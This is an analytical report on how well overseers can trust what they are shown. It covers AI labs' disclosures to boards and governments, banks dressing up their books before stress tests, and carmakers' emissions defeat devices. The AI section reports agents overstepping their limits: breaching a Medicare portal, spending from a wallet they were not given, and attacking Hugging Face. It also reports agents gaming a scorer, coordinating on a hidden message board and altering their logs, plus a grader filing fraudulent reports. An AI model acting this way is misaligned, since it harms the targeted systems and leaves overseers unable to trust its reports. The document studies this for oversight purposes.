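OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more power over the company than any informal overseer has. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, though he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could hardly tell how well they worked. She also said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

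Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that Altman told the board a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by the time of Toner's interview, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for the dismissal. That conclusion doesn't establish whether the board had received accurate information. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report.

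Toner was a party to a bitter dispute, so her general complaint deserves some caution. The example of the three features is stronger evidence because it concerns whether a document existed. She could find the discrepancy because directors are entitled to company records, a right CAISI does not have.

### The briefings of spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI followed with its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The two companies then gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had held several others that week for Senate and House committees and the White House.

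Judging by the public evidence, the committee's staff received briefings rather than demonstrations. A committee aide described the meetings as "proactive engagement" on recent developments, including what the models meant for critical infrastructure. Axios did not report that anyone at the committee saw either model at work or tried it. Both companies were still working with federal agencies to arrange access. A classified meeting may have included more than the aide described.

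Members of the same committee had recently attended a demonstration on another subject, AI models whose safeguards users had bypassed, and saw how these models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called the demonstration "very scary", and members said it made regulation feel more urgent to them. A demonstration can clearly move politicians, but their alarm is not evidence of how often the bypasses work.

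Other parts of the government had more than a briefing. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reported in May that the National Security Agency was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. An agency that uses a model for its own work can learn a lot about its abilities that the lab never mentioned. It is less likely to learn what went wrong during training, because the lab holds that information.

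### Late and missing safety reports

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a model card or system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. Several were late or missing in 2025. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one and told TechCrunch that the model did not need a separate report because it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

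Google had described its early release as experimental, and OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 was at least plausible. But labs with bad results can use similar explanations to avoid suspicion, as in Dye's theory. Even an accurate report is of limited use to officials if it arrives after the launch they were meant to judge.

In 2026 OpenAI was also late in reporting what its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had done outside the company. In June, one agent was researching medical spending for an internal test, without the safeguards of a public model. It tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency and failed. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

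Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to trace how news of the breach reached the Australian government. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there first noticed the email the next day, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute knew about the breach.

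OpenAI was therefore unaware of the breach for up to eight weeks, and then knew about it for at least four more before telling anyone in the Australian government. The company said it wanted to finish its investigation first. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). An Anthropic executive told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days.

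Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Altman may not have known about it. If he did, he left a senior minister with a better impression of the company than the facts supported.

The severity of the breach is less certain than the delay. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived code from the portal directed visitors to a page that required no login, so the agent may simply have followed the site's instructions. But OpenAI said in its email, which became public later, that the model had made the server carry out instructions and had created a small test file on it. Those actions go well beyond opening an unprotected page. OpenAI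 found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company later named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June.

OpenAI made the Medicare discovery during a review it began after a worse incident. In July, hundreds of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI took much longer to notice two of its June incidents, including one in which a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it.

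| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to Services Australia |
| Payment from the cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Mainly 8–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |

The White House cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July, following a government review. Twelve days earlier, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family had made the wallet payment. The main phase of the Hugging Face attack, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, began on the day of the clearance. OpenAI did not yet know about either incident, although it later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

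If officials had asked OpenAI's Washington staff that day for everything the company knew, they could have received an honest answer that left out both incidents, because the company's monitoring had missed them. The clearance was not necessarily a mistake, since the agents in the attack lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have.

### Evidence of candour

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from OpenAI. In September 2026, it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and six cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Some are quite damaging. In one of two new cases that OpenAI rated "critical", a model got around the blocks on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. A second model, used as an automated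 grader, did not consistently treat this as a problem. In another case, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

A company that cared only about looking safe would probably not have volunteered all this. One of the first six cases concerned notes that a model had left for itself during training, which nobody outside the company could have found. The notes included the advice "be transparent only if asked".

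OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that the company's framework is voluntary and that OpenAI adopted it after outsiders had reported that its agents were using a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, it said that its wider review was continuing and that it was looking first at cases with the most serious effects on others. The count of nineteen is therefore a minimum, and it is little help in comparing OpenAI with labs that publish no such list.

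OpenAI also let two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face attack. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the models' written reasoning. METR and Redwood found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a cybersecurity test's automated scorer worked, in order to fool it. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce them. The two organisations counted 1,200 agents on a hidden message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

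This is closer to an inspection than anything officials are known to have received under the federal arrangements. But OpenAI limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, and the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI's own 37-page report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. The agents had also worked to alter the logs of their actions, so even an inspector with full access to a lab's files cannot assume they are accurate.

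Labs have also told officials and the public that their models are dangerous. Anthropic held back a general release of Mythos because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level on its own scale, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests in December support that rating. (The word has a different meaning in OpenAI's incident reports, where it describes how serious an event was.)

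The rating was a risk for OpenAI, because the White House had asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 over a capability that seemed less advanced. But a high rating can also impress customers, and government testers might have discovered the models' abilities anyway. The rating is good evidence that OpenAI does not always play down danger, but weaker evidence of how it would handle a bad result that nobody else was likely to find.

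On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint Statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on Recent Advances in Cryptography* says that they informed the US government first and are withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed to The Record that the discovery was new and valid.

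In this case, two labs took alarming results from unreleased models to the government before they told the public, and specialists in another country confirmed the results. This is the strongest public example of candour towards national-security officials, but candour was relatively easy here. Experts can check a mathematical result, either lab could expect a competitor to find something similar soon, and the discovery made both companies look capable. A lab would gain far less from reporting that a model had deceived its testers, or that a safeguard had failed just before launch.

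### Has a lab misled a national-security body?

No proved case of a lab misleading national-security officials about a model appears to be public. The Australian delay comes closest among the incidents involving governments, but the notice was late rather than false, and the agency that received it was the victim of a breach and had not been reviewing the model. Toner's account concerns a company board. The Gemini video and the Llama 4 entry misled the public, but there is no evidence that either company gave officials the same impression.

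The absence of a known case in which a lab seriously misled officials would be reassuring if such cases usually came to light. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a lab has done this. If 8 in 10 such cases would become public, the absence of a known case should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. If only 1 in 10 would become public, the estimate should fall only to 18 per cent.

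The lower figure for discovery is probably more accurate in Washington, where the arrangements for overseeing labs are largely secret. Officials who realised they had been misled might prefer to settle the matter privately rather than admit it. A one-sided but truthful briefing would also give investigators little reason to open a case.

The timeline of the Medicare breach became public because a senator asked the Australian government for its correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament. AI labs' arrangements with informal overseers have no such process.

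## How do banks improve their books before stress tests, and what have supervisors done about it?

Bank supervisors have a continuous record of what a firm held before, during and after an examination, which nobody overseeing AI labs has. German banks submit monthly reports of each security they hold and quarterly reports of each large loan, whether or not a test is coming. Researchers have used records like these to measure how much banks improve their books for an examiner and how much of the improvement lasts.

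### How a stress test works

A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in an imagined crisis. The supervisor writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculates its effect on the bank's loans, investments and income. According to a staff memo from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), the main US scenario sets the path of 28 variables, including unemployment and share prices, and the Fed applies its own models to every bank (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*).

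The result is usually a CET1 ratio, which is the bank's common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. CET1 capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Risk-weighted assets are a total in which riskier assets count for more. A top-rated government bond may count for nothing and a loan to a shaky company for its full value. A bank with €12 billion of CET1 capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12 per cent. If it loses €4 billion in the scenario and its risk-weighted assets stay the same, the ratio falls to 8 per cent.

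Since 2020, US banks with at least $100 billion in assets have generally had to hold a "stress capital buffer". The Fed sets it by adding the drop in a bank's capital ratio in the test to a year of planned dividends. A bank that does better in the test can therefore pay more to its shareholders. European supervisors tie capital requirements less closely to the result.

A stress test starts from the bank's books as they stand on a set day, called the reference date. Suppose the bank in the example sells €10 billion of risky bonds in December, which count at full value, and buys government bonds, which count as zero. Its ratio rises from 12 to 13.3 per cent, and it will also lose less in the scenario. If it reverses the swap in January, the supervisor will spend months testing holdings that the bank had for only a few weeks.

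Passing a stress test hasn't always meant that a bank was sound. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia came 12th out of 91 banks in the European test of summer 2011 and needed a government rescue three months later. Its high rank could have come from a weak scenario as easily as from flattering books, so cases like this can't show whether banks improve their books before the test date. To find out, one has to track banks' holdings before and after that date.

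### German banks and the review of 2013

On 23 October 2013 the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it would check the assets of 130 large banks, worth about €22 trillion in total, before stress-testing the banks. The timing and criteria came as a surprise, and bank shares fell that day. But the ECB would examine the books as they stood on 31 December, which gave the banks 69 days to prepare.

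In *Stressed Banks?*, Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues (2023) used the German central bank's records to study how banks responded to the announcement of the review. They compared the 25 German banks under review with the 25 largest German banks that were not. They measured how each group's holdings changed from the three months before the announcement to the three months after it, then took the difference between the two changes. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all banks equally, such as a general preference for safe bonds at Christmas.

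| Change at reviewed banks, relative to the others | Securities | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards safe assets by 31 December | 3.5% (about €12 billion) | 2.6% (about €41 billion) |
| Cut in the riskiest assets by 31 December | 26% (2020 version of the study) | 3% |
| From July 2014, after the review | Risk back to its earlier level | Risk still lower |

"Safe" securities here are bonds rated between AAA and AA−, the ECB's top band. The riskiest are long-term bonds with lower ratings. The table's figure for the fall in the riskiest securities needs some care because it comes from an earlier version of the study, Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues (2020), which put the fall at between 26 and 33 per cent. The 2023 revision, which is closer to the text that *Management Science* published in October 2025, drops the percentage and gives only a comparison, that the effect was more than six times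 as large as for other measures of risk. A possible reason, suggested by a footnote, is that the study measures changes in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small. If the 26 per cent was a logarithmic change, the fall was about 23 per cent. Either way, it was many times larger than the 3 per cent fall for the riskiest loans.

The comparison is open to question because the reviewed banks were much larger, with average assets of €182 billion against €2 billion in the comparison group. Abbassi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only banks with assets between €20 billion and €40 billion, on either side of the €30 billion threshold for review. This left few banks, but the effects were larger.

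They also checked whether big banks improve their books every December, whether or not a review is due. If so, the same gap should have opened in the last quarters of 2012 and 2014, when no review was due. It did not, but it reappeared at the end of 2015, the reference date for the next European stress test. By then the exercise was no longer a surprise, and the banks' own supervisor had been collecting the data that revealed the gap.

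Investment funds bought the bonds, especially funds that already owned bonds issued by the reviewed banks and so had reason to prevent a fire sale. The risk therefore stayed in the financial system. Riskier bonds that had been held mostly by reviewed banks still fell in price relative to others. After the review, the reviewed banks bought riskier securities again until their holdings returned to the earlier level. Banks with more trading expertise bought back more than the rest.

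The reviewed banks moved their lending towards safer companies and, unlike with their securities, kept it there. Riskier companies that had relied on these banks could not replace the credit elsewhere, and their sales and employment were lower for more than three years. Even productive companies suffered if their credit risk was high. The shift in lending was not window-dressing, because an examiner who saw a safer loan book on 31 December would have been right to believe it. Only the changes in securities fit the description of a temporary change for the examiner's benefit. *Stressed Banks?* therefore concludes in its published abstract that liquid assets, which a bank can sell quickly, help banks to mask risk from supervisors.

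### The weakest banks in 2021 and 2023

The German study shows what banks changed. *Gaming the test?*, a later paper by three ECB economists (Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, 2025), uses confidential data from the EU-wide stress tests of 2021 and 2023 to examine which banks make such changes. The organisers published the method for the 2021 test on 13 November 2020 and for the 2023 test on 4 November 2022, so banks knew the rules seven or eight weeks before the end of the year.

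In their slides, Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025) pair each tested bank (79 for 2021 and 95 for 2023) with an untested bank of similar size, business model and risk. In the quarter before the test, the tested banks raised their CET1 ratios by an average of only 0.2 percentage points relative to their partners. But the 25% of banks that went on to do worst in the test raised their ratios by about 2 points, while the 25% that did best made no significant change.

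A rise of two percentage points is large. A bank with a ratio of 15 per cent would have to shed nearly 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets to achieve it without raising new capital. Banks mainly raised their ratios by shedding such assets, and the typical reduction was 5 per cent, according to the slides. That is hard to reconcile with the small average rise, since a 5 per cent cut would by itself lift a 15 per cent ratio by about 0.8 percentage points. Perhaps capital fell too, or the two estimates cover slightly different periods.

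While the banks made this improvement, their liquidity coverage ratio fell by 30 per cent. This ratio compares the cash and easily sold assets a bank holds with what it might have to pay out in a 30-day crisis. The banks seem to have neglected what the stress test did not measure, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers neglected whatever was not on the exam.

The timing suggests that the weak banks were mostly dressing up their books rather than sensibly strengthening themselves before a hard test. Ratios rose before the test, and the effect faded while it was under way. The change was also larger than banks' routine year-end adjustments. The effects were larger and lasted longer in 2021 than in 2023, so some of the 2021 improvement may have been real.

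The pairing is far from perfect because the ECB already tests nearly all the big banks, so the tested banks were still roughly eighteen times as large as their partners. Sorting banks by their results is also a problem, because the score is how far a bank's capital ratio falls in the scenario. If a bank cuts its risk-weighted assets without cutting its losses in proportion, those losses lower the ratio by more. Window-dressing could therefore push a bank towards the bottom quarter, which may explain some of the link between weakness and window-dressing. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because between 40 and 50 per cent of the banks in the bottom quarter were there again in the next test, against the 25 per cent expected by chance, so many of them had good reason to expect trouble.

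These banks still finished at the bottom and did not escape notice, but they started from a higher ratio. Suppose a weak bank raises its ratio from 13 to 15 per cent and then loses 6 points in the scenario. It ends at 9 per cent, instead of the roughly 7 per cent it would have reached with its ordinary books. A supervisor who ranks banks by how much they lose will still identify it, but one who checks whether each bank stays above a fixed threshold may pass it.

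Cuzzola and colleagues are not very worried about the overall effect. They had expected that banks facing the same test might all buy the same safe assets, which would be dangerous if they later had to sell them together. Instead, banks' portfolios became about 1 per cent less alike before the test and 2 per cent less alike during and after it. In their slides, the researchers still recommend monitoring weak banks more closely and warn that window-dressing may make the results less informative.

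### Where to look for window-dressing

Banks mostly reversed the changes that were easy to reverse. A bond trader can quickly sell a risky bond and buy it back in January, whereas a loan officer who cuts off a borrower loses the relationship, and often can't sell the loan. This difference between securities and loans is clearest among the riskiest assets and in what happened after the review. It is much weaker in the average shift towards safety, where loans moved by almost as large a percentage as securities and by more than three times as many euros. How easily a change can be reversed is therefore a better predictor of which changes will be extreme and temporary than of how much will change in total.

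Short-term borrowing is even easier to adjust. In a repo (repurchase agreement), a bank borrows by selling a security and promising to buy it back, often the next day. A bank can look smaller on 31 December by letting some of these deals lapse for a night or two. Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2023), in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, examined individual euro repo transactions and found sizeable drops in repo volumes around reporting dates. They traced these drops to specific rules, including the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of their risk, and the score that decides which banks are so important to the world economy that they must hold extra capital. That score relies mostly on year-end data. A working paper for the Basel Committee, the international body that sets bank standards, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, also presents causal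 evidence that banks manage their scores.

The European tests suggest that supervisors should look most closely at the banks most at risk of failing the test. A strong bank will pass anyway, so it has little reason to spend money making its books look better, but a weak one may be able to pass by doing so. A sudden improvement just before a test is therefore a warning sign, though some banks will have fixed a real problem late. The same reasoning suggests that an AI overseer should first examine whatever a lab can switch on and off without retraining its model.

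### Dates that banks cannot predict

The simplest defence is to stop telling banks in advance which day's books will be assessed. If a supervisor picks the reference date after it has passed, a bank can't improve its books just for that date. It must either keep them looking good all the time or risk being assessed on a day when they don't.

Suppose a bank can hide a risky position for €1 million a day, and a better stress-test result is worth €20 million to it. If the bank knows which day's books the supervisor will test, it can hide the position for three days and make €17 million. Now suppose the supervisor picks a day at random from the five months between 1 October and 1 March and announces it only afterwards. Three days of hiding then have only a 2 per cent chance of covering the right day, so the bank would spend €3 million for an expected gain of about €400,000. Hiding the position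 for all 152 days would cost €152 million. The bank does better to leave its books alone unless hiding the position costs less than about €130,000 a day, in which case it would gain by hiding it for the whole five months.

In the Fed's stress tests, banks with large trading operations face a "global market shock" as well as the recession scenario. This is an instant fall in prices that the Fed applies to whatever the banks held on one particular day. The Fed's rules allowed that day to fall between 1 October and 1 March, and in 2025 it proposed to widen the window. In the staff memo, Aiken and colleagues say the purpose is to capture market risks from different times of year, and they do not present the change as a defence against gaming. The final rules of September 2026 add a second market shock each year. The Fed will count whichever shock produces the larger loss, so a bank that has bought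 protection against one kind of crash may still be exposed to the other.

Stress tests measure loans and other ordinary assets as of a fixed date, which the 2025 proposals would move from 31 December to 30 September. The Fed plans to publish its draft scenarios around 15 October each year, so banks' books would already be closed when they learn what kind of recession the test assumes. Banks could still prepare for the September date as easily as for the December one. For trading positions, the same protection requires a measurement date before the scenarios come out. Otherwise a bank could buy a hedge against the exact shock in the test and drop the hedge the following week.

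The evidence that unpredictable dates work is indirect. The German bond and euro repo studies both show that banks concentrate their adjustments around dates they know about and reverse them afterwards. Banks probably wouldn't keep paying for these adjustments if they didn't know when they would count. But neither study includes a comparison group of banks that didn't know the date, so neither can measure how much unpredictable dates help.

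### Averages in place of snapshots

A supervisor can also keep the same reporting date but require a daily average over the quarter. If a bank normally borrows €30 billion through repos and cuts this to €20 billion for the last three days of a 92-day quarter, a snapshot on the final day shows €20 billion, while the daily average is €29.7 billion. To bring the average down to €20 billion, the bank would have to borrow that little all quarter, so the reported figure would reflect its usual borrowing.

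There is some real-world evidence that averaging helps. American banks calculate their leverage ratio from daily averages of their assets, and the banks that have pulled back from the American repo market at quarter-end have mostly been foreign ones whose home rules used quarter-end figures. The two groups differ in other ways, but they trade in the same market on the same days, which makes the comparison more convincing than most. Averaging requires banks to produce reliable figures every day, so it works for repo borrowing but not for the value of a factory loan, which banks don't reassess daily.

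The Fed has adopted a different kind of average. To make capital requirements less volatile, from 2028 it will set each bank's stress capital buffer from the mean of its last two annual results. The Fed expects its changes to reduce the yearly swings in requirements by about half. Each annual result still reflects the bank's books on only one day, so averaging two of them does very little about window-dressing. If a bank flatters its books once and improves its result by 1 percentage point, its buffer under the old system is 1 point lower for one year. With two-year averaging, the buffer is half a point lower for two years, which is worth almost exactly the same to the bank.

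### Registers and on-site reviews

Researchers could detect the German banks' behaviour only because they had loan and security registers. Abbassi and colleagues could track a bank's holdings of a particular bond from month to month and compare what two banks lent to the same company. A supervisor with only the published accounts would have seen a modest rise in safe assets and might have welcomed it. The loan register covered borrowers with more than €1.5 million of credit, who accounted for nearly 70 per cent of all lending in Germany. Cuzzola and colleagues used AnaCredit, a similar register for the whole euro area.

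Registers have been shown to work for detection, but they look much weaker as a deterrent. The German central bank had this information throughout, yet the reviewed banks cut their risky bonds in 2013 and again in 2015. They may have assumed that nobody would look, or that nothing would happen if somebody did, since selling a bond in November is legal. A record of what a firm did helps only if an official compares the dates and can act on the difference.

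For the ECB's review, national authorities also put together teams of their own staff, outside auditors and property valuers to check the banks' assets. More than 6,000 experts took part across the euro area. For each bank, they examined portfolios that made up at least half of its credit risk. When the ECB published the results in October 2014, it had marked down the banks' assets by about €48 billion. These were mostly loans that the banks had overvalued. Nobody could have found that in a register, which contains what the bank reports.

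An on-site team has the opposite weakness because it checks only whether the assets on the books on 31 December were worth what the bank claimed. It has no reason to ask about bonds the bank sold in November and will buy again in July. The 2013 review, the largest of its kind, caught overvalued loans while the banks were masking risk in their securities. Supervisors need both kinds of check because each finds problems the other misses.

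It is less clear whether close scrutiny changes banks' behaviour for longer. Barbieri and colleagues found that banks reduced risk more before the EU-wide tests than after them, but they also cite a 2023 study by Kok and colleagues which found that supervisors' questioning during the tests had a disciplining effect on banks. Both findings can be true if supervisors' questions improve how banks are run while the reference date encourages banks to look safer on that day.

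### Should the test itself be secret?

A bank can also prepare for the particular scenarios and models used in the test. The Fed published its scenarios each year, but until 2025 it described its models only in general terms, listing the main variables but not the equations. Banks had complained about this for years. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make the process more open, and in the same month trade groups for the large banks sued it to get more transparency and more say in the process.

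The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams set out the trade-off in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). If the regulator reveals its model, banks will invest in assets whose risk the model understates. If it keeps the model secret, banks may turn down good investments for fear of failing the test. Suppose a loan to a healthy company would earn a bank €2 million, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the secret model will overstate the loan's risk, which would cost the bank €10 million. The expected cost is €3 million, more than the loan would earn, so the bank refuses it.

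Publishing the model would solve this, but Leitner and Williams point out that supervisors could instead keep it secret and make the test easier. If the chance of harsh treatment falls to 10 per cent, the expected cost is only €1 million and the bank makes the loan. An easier test also lets some bad loans pass, so some disclosure can still be better than complete secrecy, for instance where a bank that runs short of capital would do relatively little damage. In theory, then, the best policy depends on how much disclosure would increase gaming and how much secrecy reduces good lending, and neither side has measured both.

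In October 2025, the Fed published proposals to make its stress tests more transparent, along with the models' equations and coefficients. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former vice chair for supervision, argued against this openness in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models understate, window-dress more, and buy hedges that work in the test but that no bank could keep in place during a real crisis. Banks might also copy the Fed's models instead of assessing risk themselves, which would give them all the same blind spots. He also expected the comment process to push the models toward leniency, because banks would object to every feature that raised their requirements but not to those that were too lenient.

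Barr also argued that disclosure is hard to reverse, because once the Fed has published a model, it can't return to secrecy until it has built a substantially different one. He thought the Fed should have asked for comments on whether to disclose at all before disclosing everything.

Aiken and colleagues, the staff who wrote the proposals, concede that publication could lead to a "model monoculture" and delay updates while risks build up in areas where the test is lenient. But they expect academics and analysts to find errors in the models. Banks could work out how much capital a new line of business would require and plan for it, and investors could judge banks better. Fairness is another argument for publication, since the test determines how much capital a bank must hold, and it is uncomfortable for a public body to impose a requirement worth billions of dollars using a formula that nobody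 outside can check.

Part of the dispute is about softer models, which the Fed could have adopted in secret, rather than gaming. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to some $115 billion. The staff expected other changes, chiefly to the model of banks' income, to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on estimates from the banks themselves. There is no figure for the effect of gaming. Barr noted that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

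Keeping the test models secret does not prevent all such adjustments. Barbieri and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Cornett and colleagues of American banks' temporary adjustments around the Fed's tests while the models were still secret. A bank can guess without the coefficients that government bonds will do better in a crash than junk bonds. But without the model, it cannot search for a particular asset that is risky in reality but that the model treats as safe. Publishing the model therefore does the most damage where a firm can try many options against the test before choosing one.

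### The Fed's decision

On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board adopted the changes by six votes to one, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr voted against. The Federal Reserve (2026) said the changes were meant to make the test more transparent and accountable and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. It will now invite comments each year on the scenarios and any material change to the models.

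Bao's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese-language article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the arguments that day. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, argued that the reforms preserve the test's strength by making it transparent, detailed and sensitive to risk, and will give the public more assurance that capital requirements reflect the risks banks take. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, two of the main trade groups, expected more accurate results and more careful capital planning. Barr repeated that the changes would significantly weaken the test and, with it, banks' ability to withstand a crisis.

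Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, proposes a more radical change. He thinks the Fed should stop using an increasingly hollow exercise to set capital requirements, and should instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. There is a good case for this, because banks have less to gain from polishing results that don't automatically determine their capital requirements. But it would also give supervisors more discretion, which is what the banks went to court about, and it would depend on officials being willing to press a bank when they find something wrong.

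The latest results don't show who is right. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that large banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any test since the 2020 reform. The banks then announced record payouts to shareholders. Barr had already described the proposed 2026 scenario as mild by past standards, and the models had also changed, so the good results could reflect an easier test, stronger banks or better preparation. The Fed had also decided to leave capital buffers unchanged that year, which gave banks less reason than usual to prepare.

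The Fed can check Barr's prediction. If he is right, banks will gradually move into assets that look less risky under the published models than under the banks' own risk estimates. The Fed collects detailed data from the banks every month and every quarter, so it could look for that shift the way researchers looked for the missing bonds in Germany. The 2025 proposals would make this easier by requiring some additional data, but harder by no longer requiring supporting documents that average more than 10,000 pages per bank.

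## How did cars cheat emissions tests, and how do regulators now catch them?

Banks prepare for a stress test by changing what they hold on a date they know, but some carmakers went further. They knew every detail of the official emissions test, so they programmed their cars to detect it, run cleanly until it ended and pollute more on the road. Hardware or software that weakens a vehicle's emissions controls outside test conditions is called a defeat device. The most famous one was discovered because outsiders could obtain ordinary cars and measure their emissions. Outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model in this way unless the lab agrees.

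### The laboratory test

To sell a model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own for California. The evidence for certification comes mainly from laboratory tests. The car is placed on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published speed profile second by second while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American profile, FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres, in a room kept between 20 and 30°C.

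Regulators fixed and published the test conditions so that any laboratory could repeat the test and a company that failed couldn't blame bad luck or a biased examiner. But an engine computer can check for every fixed feature of the test, because it already measures speed, temperature, air pressure and running time to control the engine.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, divide a defeat device into two parts. One detects signs that rule out a test, and the other changes how the engine runs when one is present. The detection can be crude as long as it never mistakes a test for a real trip, which would get the company caught. The opposite mistake only makes the car run cleanly for a while. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors' Cadillacs used air conditioning as a sign that no test was under way, because laboratories then tested cars with it off. When a driver switched it on, the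 engine got a richer fuel mixture, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide over the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

Carmakers have more to gain from cheating with diesel engines. Diesels produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs, and every way of reducing them has a drawback. Sending some exhaust back through the engine lowers NOx but makes more soot, which wears out the particle filter. A "lean NOx trap" stores the gas for up to five minutes and then needs a burst of extra fuel to clear it. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) sprays a urea solution into the exhaust from a tank that needs refilling. A carmaker that turns these systems down on the road can offer better fuel economy, a longer-lasting filter or, with a smaller urea tank, a bigger boot.

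### What Volkswagen built

Volkswagen admitted the facts of its emissions cheating in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Department of Justice. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel for the American market, and their supervisors realised that it could not meet the stricter NOx limit due in 2007 and still attract enough buyers. The supervisors had software written to detect the standard tests, an idea borrowed from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. In May 2006 one engineer warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was "pure" cycle-beating and could not be used in that form. Others objected that autumn, and in November they briefed a supervisor in charge of engine development. The supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

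Volkswagen's scheme lasted nine years and involved several departments, but the engineers who objected took their concerns to superiors, some of whom were running the scheme. Involving more people therefore probably raises the chance of a leak less than it would if each person decided independently whether to leak.

Contag and colleagues worked out how the software detected an emissions test. The check was named the "acoustic condition" in the code. When the engine started, the software checked that the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within certain limits. It then tracked the distance driven over time. Each official test follows a known distance-time curve, and the software stored one curve above it and one below. Once the car had strayed outside every stored pair of curves, the software ruled out a test and switched to its road settings.

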